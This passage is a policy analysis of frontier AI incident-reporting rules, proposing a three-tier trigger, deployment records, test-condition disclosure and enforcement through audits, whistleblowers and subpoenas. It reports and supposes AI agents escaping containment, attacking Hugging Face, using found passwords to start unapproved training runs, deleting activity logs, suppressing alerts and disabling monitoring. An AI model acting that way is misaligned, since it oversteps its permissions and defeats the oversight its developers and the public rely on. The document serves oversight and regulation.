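OpenAI wants California to add to SB 53 a duty to monitor for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, in the wording Engadget quotes. The word "could" is useful because it covers near misses. But the conduct must meet both conditions, so the amendment might not cover an agent that takes over a website without reading anything confidential. It would probably also exclude the late-May activity, when agents reached the internet but had not yet attacked anyone. A company could also fulfill a duty to monitor without reporting anything to the state.

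Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, when he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was published on November 18 and recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the summary on the Governor of California's website. The summary does not define the new incidents, and that definition will determine whether the change works. A definition of "loss of control" that did not require injury would cover the Hugging Face attack, but companies could still disagree about whether a ten-minute escape counts.

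The Carnegie Endowment's report, by Singer and colleagues, adds that California has to decide how officials will sort incident reports by urgency. This becomes more important as the definition of an incident widens.

A disclosure rule could cover near misses by treating them as incidents, as Wei and Heim would. A regulator could also leave them to the voluntary channel that CSET proposes. But the late-May activity at OpenAI, the warning that outsiders most needed, was a near miss.

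### A three-tier trigger

A better rule would drop the injury requirement and set deadlines according to how far a model has gone. The draft below combines the proposals.

| Tier | Trigger | First report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model enters or alters an outsider's system without permission, contributes to a death or serious injury, or is still running outside its developer's control; or someone steals its weights | Within 24 hours |
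| 2 | A model crosses a limit set by its developer, or defeats the monitoring, but the developer has contained it and no outsider's system is involved | Within 72 hours |
| 3 | A safeguard stops a model that tries to do any of these things | Counted in a quarterly summary |

The rule would apply during training, testing and internal use as well as after release. The clock would start when anyone working for the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe the event had happened. Connected actions would count as one event, which would move to a higher tier if it got worse.

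Tests need an exception, but only for conduct the testers have authorised. In one test KQED describes, a researcher asked an early Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and report back. It did, and then found a way to reach the wider internet. Under the draft rule, Anthropic would not have to report the breakout the researcher asked for, but would have to report the model's access to the wider internet.

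Four invented events show where the boundaries lie.

| Invented event | Tier | Must the developer report it in California today? |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training reaches the internet without permission and reads a public web page. Engineers stop it after ten minutes. | 2 | No |
| A developer's coding agent finds a supplier's password and opens the supplier's customer database. | 1 | No |
| A monitor blocks an agent that is trying to delete its own activity log. | 3 | Probably not |
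| Testers ask a model to break out of a sealed copy of a network. It succeeds and goes no further. | None | No |

The second event belongs in Tier 1 even if the agent changes nothing, because the supplier needs to know that its password is no longer secret. The first would also belong in Tier 1 if the model had logged in to a stranger's account to read the page.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to file a Tier 2 report on the late-May activity. Even if the team first saw it on May 31, the deadline would have been June 3, about five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The Tier 1 report on the attack itself would have been due on July 21, the same day OpenAI disclosed it publicly, so nearly all of the benefit would have come from the Tier 2 report.

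Whether a report was due in June would also have depended on when the reporting clock started. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the other team had seen, so a rule that started the clock only when senior managers knew would have produced no report in June.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. Someone at the regulator would have had to read it, recognise the danger and ask OpenAI what it had done to close off the agents' access. OpenAI already had the same facts in late May and continued testing.

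### Would the regulator drown in reports?

A rough calculation suggests that a small agency could manage the reports from a broad trigger, although the usual objection is that trivial ones would overwhelm it. Suppose five large developers each have 80 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events a year, and one event in ten is in Tier 1. The figure of 80 comes from California's complaint and is treated here as one year's total for a typical company. An official might spend 80 hours on a Tier 1 event, six on a Tier 2 event and 40 on each quarterly summary.

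| Type of report | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Tier 2 | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |
| Quarterly summaries | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | | 6,160 |

Four officials, each working 1,600 hours a year, could do this. If Tier 1 and Tier 2 events were ten times as common, the agency would need 34. That would be a large expense, but 4,000 escapes a year would be a serious problem. NHTSA, by comparison, expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year.

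The OECD's monitor recorded an average of more than 300 AI incidents a month in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Most are unrelated to frontier developers losing control of a model. Even if officials spent six hours on each of 300 incidents a month, they would need only about 14 more staff.

The estimate depends much more on how the law counts an event. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent's conduct were a separate incident, the attack would produce about 700 reports, which at six hours each would occupy more than two and a half officials for a year. Blocked attempts could be even more numerous, so Tier 3 requires only totals.

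The least certain assumption is the 80 hours for a Tier 1 event, which is enough to question a developer's explanation but not to investigate independently. OpenAI, with help from outside advisers, took more than five weeks to publish its full report on the Hugging Face attack. If the regulator investigated five events a year itself and spent 2,000 hours on each, it would need about ten officials instead of four, and some would have to be security specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

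## What should a standard AI deployment record contain, and who should see it?

A deployment record is a standard entry describing one use of one model. The company running the model keeps it up to date while that use lasts. The record would state what the model is supposed to do, which systems it can reach, how much of its work people check, and whether the same model is doing similar work elsewhere. Regulators can learn from an incident report that a model has crossed a limit, but they also need these facts to judge how serious that is. With a deployment record, they would have them in advance. No law yet requires frontier developers to keep such records, but researchers have designed most of the parts.

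### What each record should describe

US and European laws mostly require developers to report on each model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works poorly for AI agents, because an agent's risk depends on its tools, its permissions and where it is used, all of which can change after release.

| One record for each | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test results and general safeguards | What each team or customer lets the model do |
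| Product | The tools and safeguards that every customer gets | Customers' own settings, and work inside the developer |
| Large customer use | Access to outside systems, such as patient records | Smaller customers, and work inside the developer |
| Internal deployment | Use of models to build, test or monitor other models | Everything outside the company |

Products are the easiest of these to document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public sources to fill in 45 fields on each of 30 widely used agents. It has information for 1,123 of the 1,350 fields, but none for 135 of the 240 safety fields. The index leaves out agents that companies use only in-house. It also shows why a product record can't describe every customer's use. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, where businesses build their own agents, a person must approve an agent's actions by default, but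 a business can also set up agents that start automatically and run without approval.

Combining model records with deployment records would probably work best. The developer would file one entry for each model version, with its test results and general safeguards, and a short linked record for each product, internal deployment and large customer use. A customer's use might count as large if the model does more than 10,000 hours of unsupervised work a month. The developer and the customer would each fill in the parts of the customer's record they know about.

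The law would also have to define what counts as one deployment. Otherwise, a developer could file a single record for "software engineering" that covered hundreds of projects. A workable rule is to require a separate record whenever the purpose, the set of permissions or the person responsible differs.

Some practices from subsidised housing would carry over to AI deployment records, including permanent identification numbers, common definitions, a named party that must file, and an end date. But a building stays in one place where an inspector can count its flats, while a model can run as thousands of copies at once and may be replaced by its developer within months. There is no equivalent of the thorough check that housing agencies make when a building is finished, because a deployment keeps changing. Annual updates would be too slow, since a developer can change an agent's permissions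 in an afternoon.

Unlike a housing number, which belongs to a building, an AI record number should belong to the use and stay the same when the developer installs a new version of the model. Otherwise, each update would separate the record from its earlier history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares AI identifiers to an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its maintenance and incident history. The paper proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session. That is too narrow a unit for regulatory filings, because the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed 700 records. The company could instead keep session identifiers in its own logs and mark each with the record number, so that an investigator who started with one suspicious session could find the right record.

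### The fields

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an "agent card" that could list an agent's underlying system, tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies involved. The paper counts a model as deployed even if only its developer uses it. The fields below adapt the agent card and add what a regulator would need to follow a deployment over time.

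| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Record number | A permanent number for this use, which also appears in the company's logs |
| Organisations | Legal names of the developer and of whoever runs the model |
| Model and version | The exact version in use, with a link to the model entry |
| Purpose | A category from a fixed list, and a short description of the work |
| Tools and permissions | The software through which the model acts, the systems it can read, and those it can change |
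| Human control | Actions that need approval, the share of work that people check, and the longest run without a person |
| Scale | Hours of unsupervised work a month, and the most copies running at once |
| Capability results | The most relevant tests, their conditions, and how those differ from real use |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, limits on access, and ways to stop the model |
| Responsible person | A named employee with the power to stop the deployment |
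| Incidents | The number of every incident report about this use |
| Changes | A dated list of changes, with who approved them |
| Start and end | The day the use began, and the day the model lost its last permission |

The end date depends on permissions because a project can finish on paper while its agent still has access to a company's servers.

Agent documentation omits scale of use more often than any other field, which makes incident rates hard to calculate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates accident rates for driverless cars from the number of miles driven, which California collects. No such figure was available for deepfakes, so the paper estimates use from the "stars" that programmers had given to eight software projects on GitHub. A developer could supply a far better number from its own billing or computing records.

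Each answer also needs a label showing how sure the company is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) has reporters mark dates and some other answers as known, estimated or unknown. Staufer and colleagues separate "none" from "none found" and "not applicable". Labels like these would prevent the problem in the housing data, where "no" sometimes seems to have meant that nobody had asked.

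Deployment records would also shorten incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing incident forms differ in how they identify an AI system. The European Commission's form has fields for serial numbers and software versions, while the OECD's focuses more on how people were using the system. A developer that had already filed a deployment record could cite the record's number and spend the first 72 hours describing what went wrong.

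When an agent starts a copy of itself with the same purpose and permissions, the copy can stay under the original's record. A copy with different permissions needs a separate record that names the original, so that investigators can trace a chain of agents back to the first one.

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch AI, uses its own model to fix bugs in its software. It opens a deployment record on March 1, 2027, changes the deployment on April 1, and has an incident on May 11.

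| Field | March 1 | April 1, after an update | May 18, after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | LAR-0017 | No change | No change |
| Organisations | Larch AI is both developer and user | No change | No change |
| Model and version | Larch 4.0 | Larch 4.1 | No change |
| Purpose | Software maintenance: repairs internal tools | Also repairs training code | Internal tools only |
| Tools and permissions | Can edit internal tools; no internet access | Can also edit training code and read build logs | Loses access to training code and build logs |
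| Human control | Engineers approve every change; runs of up to 2 hours | Engineers approve one change in five; runs of up to 12 hours | Engineers approve every change; runs of up to 2 hours |
| Scale | 3,000 hours a month, 20 copies (estimated) | 12,000 hours a month, 60 copies (estimated) | 3,000 hours a month, 20 copies (estimated) |
| Capability results | Hacking tests allowed 10 million tokens a task; real work uses up to 5 million | Same test limit; real work uses up to 50 million | New tests at 50 million tokens due by June 30 |
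| Safeguards | An automated monitor reads all actions; any engineer on duty can stop the agent | No change | Monitor also blocks passwords that Larch has not issued to the agent |
| Responsible person | Head of developer tools (named) | No change | No change |
| Incidents | None | None | LAR-INC-004, May 11 |
| Changes | Record opened | New version, wider permissions, less review; approved by the head of research | Stopped May 11; restarted May 18 with narrower permissions |
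| Start and end | Started March 1; no end date | No change | No change |

On May 11, the agent finds an administrator's password in a build log, an automatic record of how a program was put together. It uses the password to start a training run that nobody approved. The monitor raises an alarm after 50 minutes, and an engineer stops the agent. Under the three-tier rule proposed earlier, this is a Tier 2 event, which Larch must report within 72 hours.

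Officials who opened the record would see that Larch had widened the agent's permissions and cut human review on the same day, 40 days before the incident. They would also see that the agent was using up to five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as it had been allowed in testing. They could search for other deployments of Larch 4.1 that can read build logs, and ask whether those logs contain passwords too.

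The hours of use would let readers convert counts into rates, as they can with mileage in crash reports. If the monitor blocked three attempts to exceed the agent's permissions in March and 12 in April, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours in both months, based on Larch's estimates of 3,000 hours of use in March and 12,000 in April.

For the record to be useful, Larch must enter a new model version, wider permissions, less human review or the removal of a safeguard before the change takes effect. It could update the deployment's scale every quarter. It should be able to narrow an agent's permissions immediately and record the change afterward, so that nobody has to finish a form before stopping a dangerous agent. Larch should also add new entries without deleting old ones. Sidhu and colleagues similarly recommend a time-stamped log of model updates, changes to safeguards and tools, and approvals,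 stored so that later tampering is detectable.

### Why a capability score needs its test conditions

An AI agent's test score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *Messier* (2026) defines a scaffold as the system that turns the model's outputs into actions and processes what comes back. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code.

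A scaffold can even account for nearly all of an agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test in which agents retrieve data through an unreliable interface. Agents using Kimi and Claude models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a program with fixed rules and no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold already handled the errors that the test was meant to pose. The scoring program also never checked whether the submitted data were correct.

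The token budget for each task also matters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Larch's tests in the example stopped at 10 million, so they could have missed abilities its agent had in real work.

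Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 hacking tasks and the same tools. Developer A reports a score of 58 per cent and Developer B reports 36 per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 58% | 36% |
| Attempts allowed per task | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | Off | On; the model refuses 40 of the 100 tasks |
| Score with one attempt, safeguards off | 25% | 60% |
| Score with three attempts, safeguards off | 58% | 94% |

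Model B is much better at hacking than Model A, although A looks more dangerous. A succeeds on only 25 per cent of attempts, but it scored 58 per cent because it had three attempts at each task (1 − 0.75^3). B succeeds on 60 per cent of attempts, but its safeguards left it only 60 tasks to try, so it completed 36. That score reflects the risk from customers who can't get past the safeguards. With three attempts at each task and no safeguards, B would score 94 per cent (1 − 0.4^3), which reflects the risk if somebody steals the model or the developer runs it internally without safeguards.

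A reader could not calculate the last two rows from the published scores. Even a reader who knew the test conditions could only estimate these values, because real attempts are not independent and the refused tasks may be harder than the others. Developers therefore have to run the tests under more than one set of conditions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) recommends reporting both single-attempt and multi-attempt results, since an agent that generates 40 mediocre solutions and picks the best may beat one that writes a single good solution.

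For each score, the model entry should state:

- the model version, and any extra training for the test
- the scaffold, tools and internet access
- the number of attempts, and how the tester chose among them
- the token budget for each task
- which safeguards were on
- how the tester decided that an answer was correct.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, already covers much of this. It requires developers to list the methods they used to get the best performance from a model, so that outsiders can judge whether they tried hard enough. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that scores are comparable only if testers fix and disclose the operating system, application versions and scaffold.

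A regulator could ask for two results on each important test. One would use a common scaffold, budget and number of attempts, so that readers could compare developers. The other would use whatever set-up produces the model's best result. The common set-up will suit some models better than others, but the gap between the two results would show how much a model gains from a better scaffold.

### Who should see each field

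Outside researchers can do work that a small regulator has no time for, such as comparing how much human review different developers require for the same kind of task. They don't need every server's name to do this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests limiting access by the amount of detail and the number of records a person can see. The division below follows that idea.

| Field | Public | Vetted researchers also see | Regulator only |
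|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, organisations, start and end | All | | |
| Model and version | Released models | | Unreleased models |
| Purpose | Category | Description | |
| Tools and permissions | | Types of system the model can read or change | Names of systems, inspected at the company |
| Human control | Share of work that people check | Approval rules and longest run | |
| Scale | A range | Exact figures | |
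| Capability results | Scores and test conditions | Examples of the model's work | Details that could help someone build a weapon |
| Safeguards | General type | Design, and weaknesses already repaired | Settings, and weaknesses not yet repaired |
| Responsible person | An office to contact | | Name and telephone number |
| Incidents | Number, tier and a short summary | Causes and repairs | Full reports |
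| Changes | Date and type | Reasons | Who approved them |

For internal deployments, the public column could appear after a six-month delay, so that rivals would not learn about a project while it was new. Researchers and the regulator would see their columns without this delay.

Kolt and colleagues would be stricter about purpose and would give information on a model's applications only to governments. That is reasonable for a detailed description, but rivals would learn almost nothing from a category such as "software maintenance", since developers already say publicly that they use their models to write code.

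The regulator should choose the researchers. Kolt and colleagues want experts who know a relevant field, are good at finding weaknesses and can keep information secure. If the developer chooses them, it can also set the terms of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI let outsiders investigate its models but not how well its safeguards had worked.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

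The delay and the broad categories would keep most commercially sensitive plans from rivals, and the record would not include a model's design, training data or code. Facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety are harder to handle. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new method for making a model follow its developer's intentions, which is a safeguard and also improves the product. The developer could ask the regulator to restrict access to such an item, and the public record would then show that something had been withheld.

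The security objection is stronger, because a database of which agents can change which systems, and how closely people watch them, would be valuable to an attacker. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that even simple identifiers could help attackers target particular agents and their users. The names of systems should therefore stay at the company, where officials can inspect them, and passwords should never enter the record. Even then, someone who stole the database would learn which companies check their agents least. That risk is a good reason to keep the record short, but without the field on human control, officials couldn't find the same weakness before an attacker did.

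Privacy matters most for customer records. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that if agents do much of what people now do, information about agents may amount to information about their users. A deployment record avoids most of this problem because it describes how a business uses a model and includes no conversations or personal files. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from anonymised data, so not collecting personal details is safer than anonymising them.

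Companies also worry about lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage developers from testing rigorously. The record reduces this temptation by showing when a company has not tested. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues that reporting incidents can lower a company's legal risk by documenting that it acted with care. This is true of careful companies, but a careless company's record would help an injured person prove that managers knew an agent had too much access. That is a weak argument against keeping records.

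Officials need to know an AI system's permissions and hours of use to interpret an incident. Disclosure rules limited to critical incidents would not collect this information routinely, and companies may be unable to reconstruct it months later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, would concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules are cumbersome and can fail to produce useful information. Unused fields do waste time, and a regulator could delete any field that nobody had used after two years.

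### What the records would cost

No published estimate covers records of this kind, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a large developer releases four model versions a year and has ten products, 60 internal deployments and 100 large customer uses. Assume also that all the records are new and that staff time costs $150 an hour.

| Type of entry | Number | Hours to open each | Hours a year to update each | Total hours |
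|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Product | 10 | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| Internal deployment | 60 | 12 | 12 | 1,440 |
| Large customer use (developer's part) | 100 | 4 | 2 | 600 |
| Total | 174 | | | 2,540 |

The developer would spend about $381,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Its customers would together spend another $150,000 if each worked ten hours on their part. Five such developers would file 870 entries, and one official spending two hours on each could read nearly all of them in a year.

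The least certain number is the 60 internal deployments. With 600, the developer's cost would rise to about $2.3 million, still under 0.5 per cent of that revenue. The estimate leaves out new software to manage the records and the extra capability tests, which could cost much more than the paperwork. A company could reduce the cost by filling in model versions, permissions and hours automatically from systems it already runs.

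Most uses don't need a full record. An internal assistant that drafts advertisements could have a single line giving its category, its model version and the person responsible for it. The full record could apply when a model can change important systems or spend money without approval, works alone for more than an hour, or helps to build, test or monitor other models.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents at smaller companies. A threshold of this kind would cover those agents too. On the assumptions above, a start-up with one frontier model, one product and eight internal deployments would spend about 270 hours, or $41,000, on reporting. That is about 0.4 per cent of the $10 million that IBM spent on a model well behind the frontier, so a company that can train a frontier model can afford it. Small businesses that only buy access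 to a frontier model would file nothing unless they used it on a large scale.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can describe their own products and internal deployments like any other developer, but they can't know how other people use the model. The duty to file a record for a large deployment by someone else should therefore fall on whoever runs the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that companies that rent out computing power could help identify large deployments, though this would miss people who own their hardware and could lead to intrusive monitoring of customers. The model entry should also record that the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

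## How can missing, late or false disclosures be detected and punished?

A developer that is thinking of hiding an incident can weigh what it would gain against what it would risk. In purely financial terms, concealment pays when:

gain from concealment > chance of detection × penalty

In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum equals about 17.5 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, and about 26 minutes for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

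Suppose that reporting an escape would delay the $20 billion company's next model by two weeks and cost it $20 million in profit. If the state has a 25 per cent chance of discovering a concealed escape, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $250,000. Even if detection were certain, the company would be $19 million better off concealing the escape. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million for reporting to be cheaper than concealment.

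| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| New York and Illinois, for a missing or false company disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | 0.07% for a full year | 0.002% for a full year |
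| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

Only the European maximum fine is large enough to affect whether concealing the escape is profitable. For the $20 billion company it is $600 million, so concealment would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed about 3 per cent. This assumes that the European Commission would impose the maximum, which it might not do for a single unreported incident.

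The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and the possibility that one concealed incident involves several violations. A California developer that hid an escape might also violate its own safety framework and make a false statement about its compliance, but three maximum penalties would total only $3 million.

California's penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, although every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A start-up with $400 million in revenue therefore has to report these incidents but can't be fined under that provision if it doesn't.

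A fixed maximum penalty also gives a company that has missed a deadline little reason to report at all. A penalty that grows each day, like the one for late reports of automated-vehicle crashes, makes reporting late cheaper than not reporting. New York and Illinois will charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but that is too little to matter to a company that takes in more than a thousand times as much.

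### Penalties that discourage looking

Larger fines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose a company has 20 escapes a year, and each one it reports costs it $500,000 in fines, follow-up work and bad publicity. Thorough monitoring would find 18, at a total cost of $9 million, while weak monitoring would find four, at a cost of $2 million. The company saves $7 million by looking less carefully, and it misses no deadline in California, where the reporting period starts only when a developer "discovers" an incident.

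A law can reduce this temptation by fining developers for failing to report an escape but not punishing the escape itself. It can also make monitoring and record-keeping separate duties, so that switching off a monitor or deleting a log is a violation even if nothing else went wrong. Under the "reasonable belief" test in the New York and Illinois laws, a log showing that an alert went unread for a month could prove that the report was late.

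The logs have to be stored where the models can't alter them, because a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

A duty to monitor also requires a way to measure how well the monitoring works. An auditor could stage harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team. If the company caught 12 of 20, its detection rate would be about 60 per cent, so if it had reported 30 real escapes, there were probably about 50. The true number could be higher, because staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones.

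### What each method can find

A company can fail to report an incident it knows about, report it late, describe it falsely, or never notice it. No single detection method is good at finding all four.

| Method | No report | Late report | False report | Incident the company never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audit | Missing published documents; missing incident reports only indirectly | Published documents | Sometimes | Unlikely |
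| California's voluntary verifiers | If the company agrees to the check | If the company agrees to the check | If given internal records | Sometimes, by testing the model |
| Staff who speak up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Victims and researchers | If the incident reaches them | If they know when it happened | Sometimes | Yes |
| Official demands for records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the logs exist |

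### Audits and verifiers

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must understand frontier safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must supply all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can restrict copying and make the auditor read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

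METR points out that the auditor determines whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework, and whether it published its transparency reports, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

The audit also does not directly cover incident reporting. The statute requires the auditor to check compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could still find a concealed incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. But these provisions do not require the auditor to compare the developer's logs with the reports it sent to the state.

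An auditor could make such a comparison by reading only a sample of the logs. Suppose a company's monitors raised 5,000 alerts in a year and staff dismissed 50 that they should have reported. An auditor who checked 100 alerts at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. With 300 alerts, the chance would be more than 95 per cent. This check would miss events that raised no alert.

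An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators dropped that requirement. Trade associations had objected to a separate bill on AI auditors because the field had no agreed standards, no rules of professional conduct and too few people to do the work.

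The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 deal with this objection. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, no one may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law in California without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the "independent verification organisation", for those that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

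Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. For now, California regulates the auditors, but a frontier developer with something to hide can decline to hire one.

Auditors who depend on developers for work also have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The state's expert panel responded in November by recommending that California consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel would also license auditors and could take away the licences of those that lost their independence. State assignment is a stronger remedy than a conflict-of-interest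 rule, which can forbid an auditor to own a company's shares but cannot remove its incentive to please the company to win next year's contract.

Auditing the substance of developers' reports would detect more false ones than Illinois's check of procedure. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators read a developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish their opinion of the report's conclusions and redactions. California's panel wants verifiers to give regulators unredacted findings. Both are still proposals.

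### Staff who speak up

Employees can detect deliberate concealment better than outsiders can, because they may have seen both the incident and the decision not to report it. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

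In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this definition leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees who do not work on these risks. She adds that the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages, so a person who loses a job may face a long lawsuit with an uncertain reward. The law does let courts award lawyers' fees. Once an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct.

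METR explains that another California law protects all employees in the state who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of SB 53 or any other statute. An engineer on a product team who knew that the company had lied in its transparency report would therefore be protected for reporting it, so the objection about employees is only partly right.

The same engineer would be in a weaker position after an escape that injured nobody. SB 53 generally does not require a company to report such an escape, so keeping quiet about it is not a breach. The engineer would have to argue that the company had broken its own framework or some other law, such as a ban on hacking. A wider definition of a reportable incident would also protect more of the people who know about incidents.

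Illinois's protection may be broader. Its law forbids retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith and does not say who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may cover people who go to the press. New York's law contains no whistleblower rules, according to Gluck. In Europe, the AI Office has an online reporting tool, and EU law protects employees whose contracts fall under it. California's panel recommended extending the state's protections to contractors and former employees, which would address part of Luskin's criticism.

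Whistleblowers are still an unreliable way to detect violations. Very few people may know about an incident, so even an anonymous report could identify its author. Employees also cannot report an escape that the company's monitors missed.

### Victims, researchers and subpoenas

Outsiders can find incidents that a developer has not noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. When state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, the letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) relied on Hugging Face's technical report for its account of the intrusion. A victim with weaker security might have seen nothing, or might not have known which developer to contact. Outsiders also can't see an incident that stays inside the company.

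Researchers can check a company's claims by testing its released models, but the company can withdraw their access. The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues found that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The report favoured a legal safe harbour for independent evaluation. A safe harbour would help researchers check capability claims but would not show them internal deployments.

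Officials can subpoena a company for records that outsiders cannot see. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August under its law against deceptive trade practices, and California served one in the autumn. A subpoena can reveal whether a company deliberately withheld, delayed or falsified a disclosure, because investigators can compare internal messages and logs with what the company reported. But officials have to suspect a problem before they send one, and the company may resist.

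In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company answered with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts, and redacted copies" of some communications, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Whichever account is right, California was still seeking answers four months after the attack. A duty to keep specified logs and produce them within a fixed number of days would leave less room for dispute than a broad demand for documents.

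### Enforcement so far

No court or agency is publicly known to have penalised a developer under SB 53. The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework required special safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the wording was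 ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. OpenAI's reading may be correct, but OpenAI explained it in the safety report published with the model, when it could have removed the ambiguity by publishing a revised framework before the release. The case also shows that a self-written rule is hard to enforce, because the company that drafts it can later argue about what it meant. A regulator could respond by reading an ambiguous promise in the way that better protects the public.

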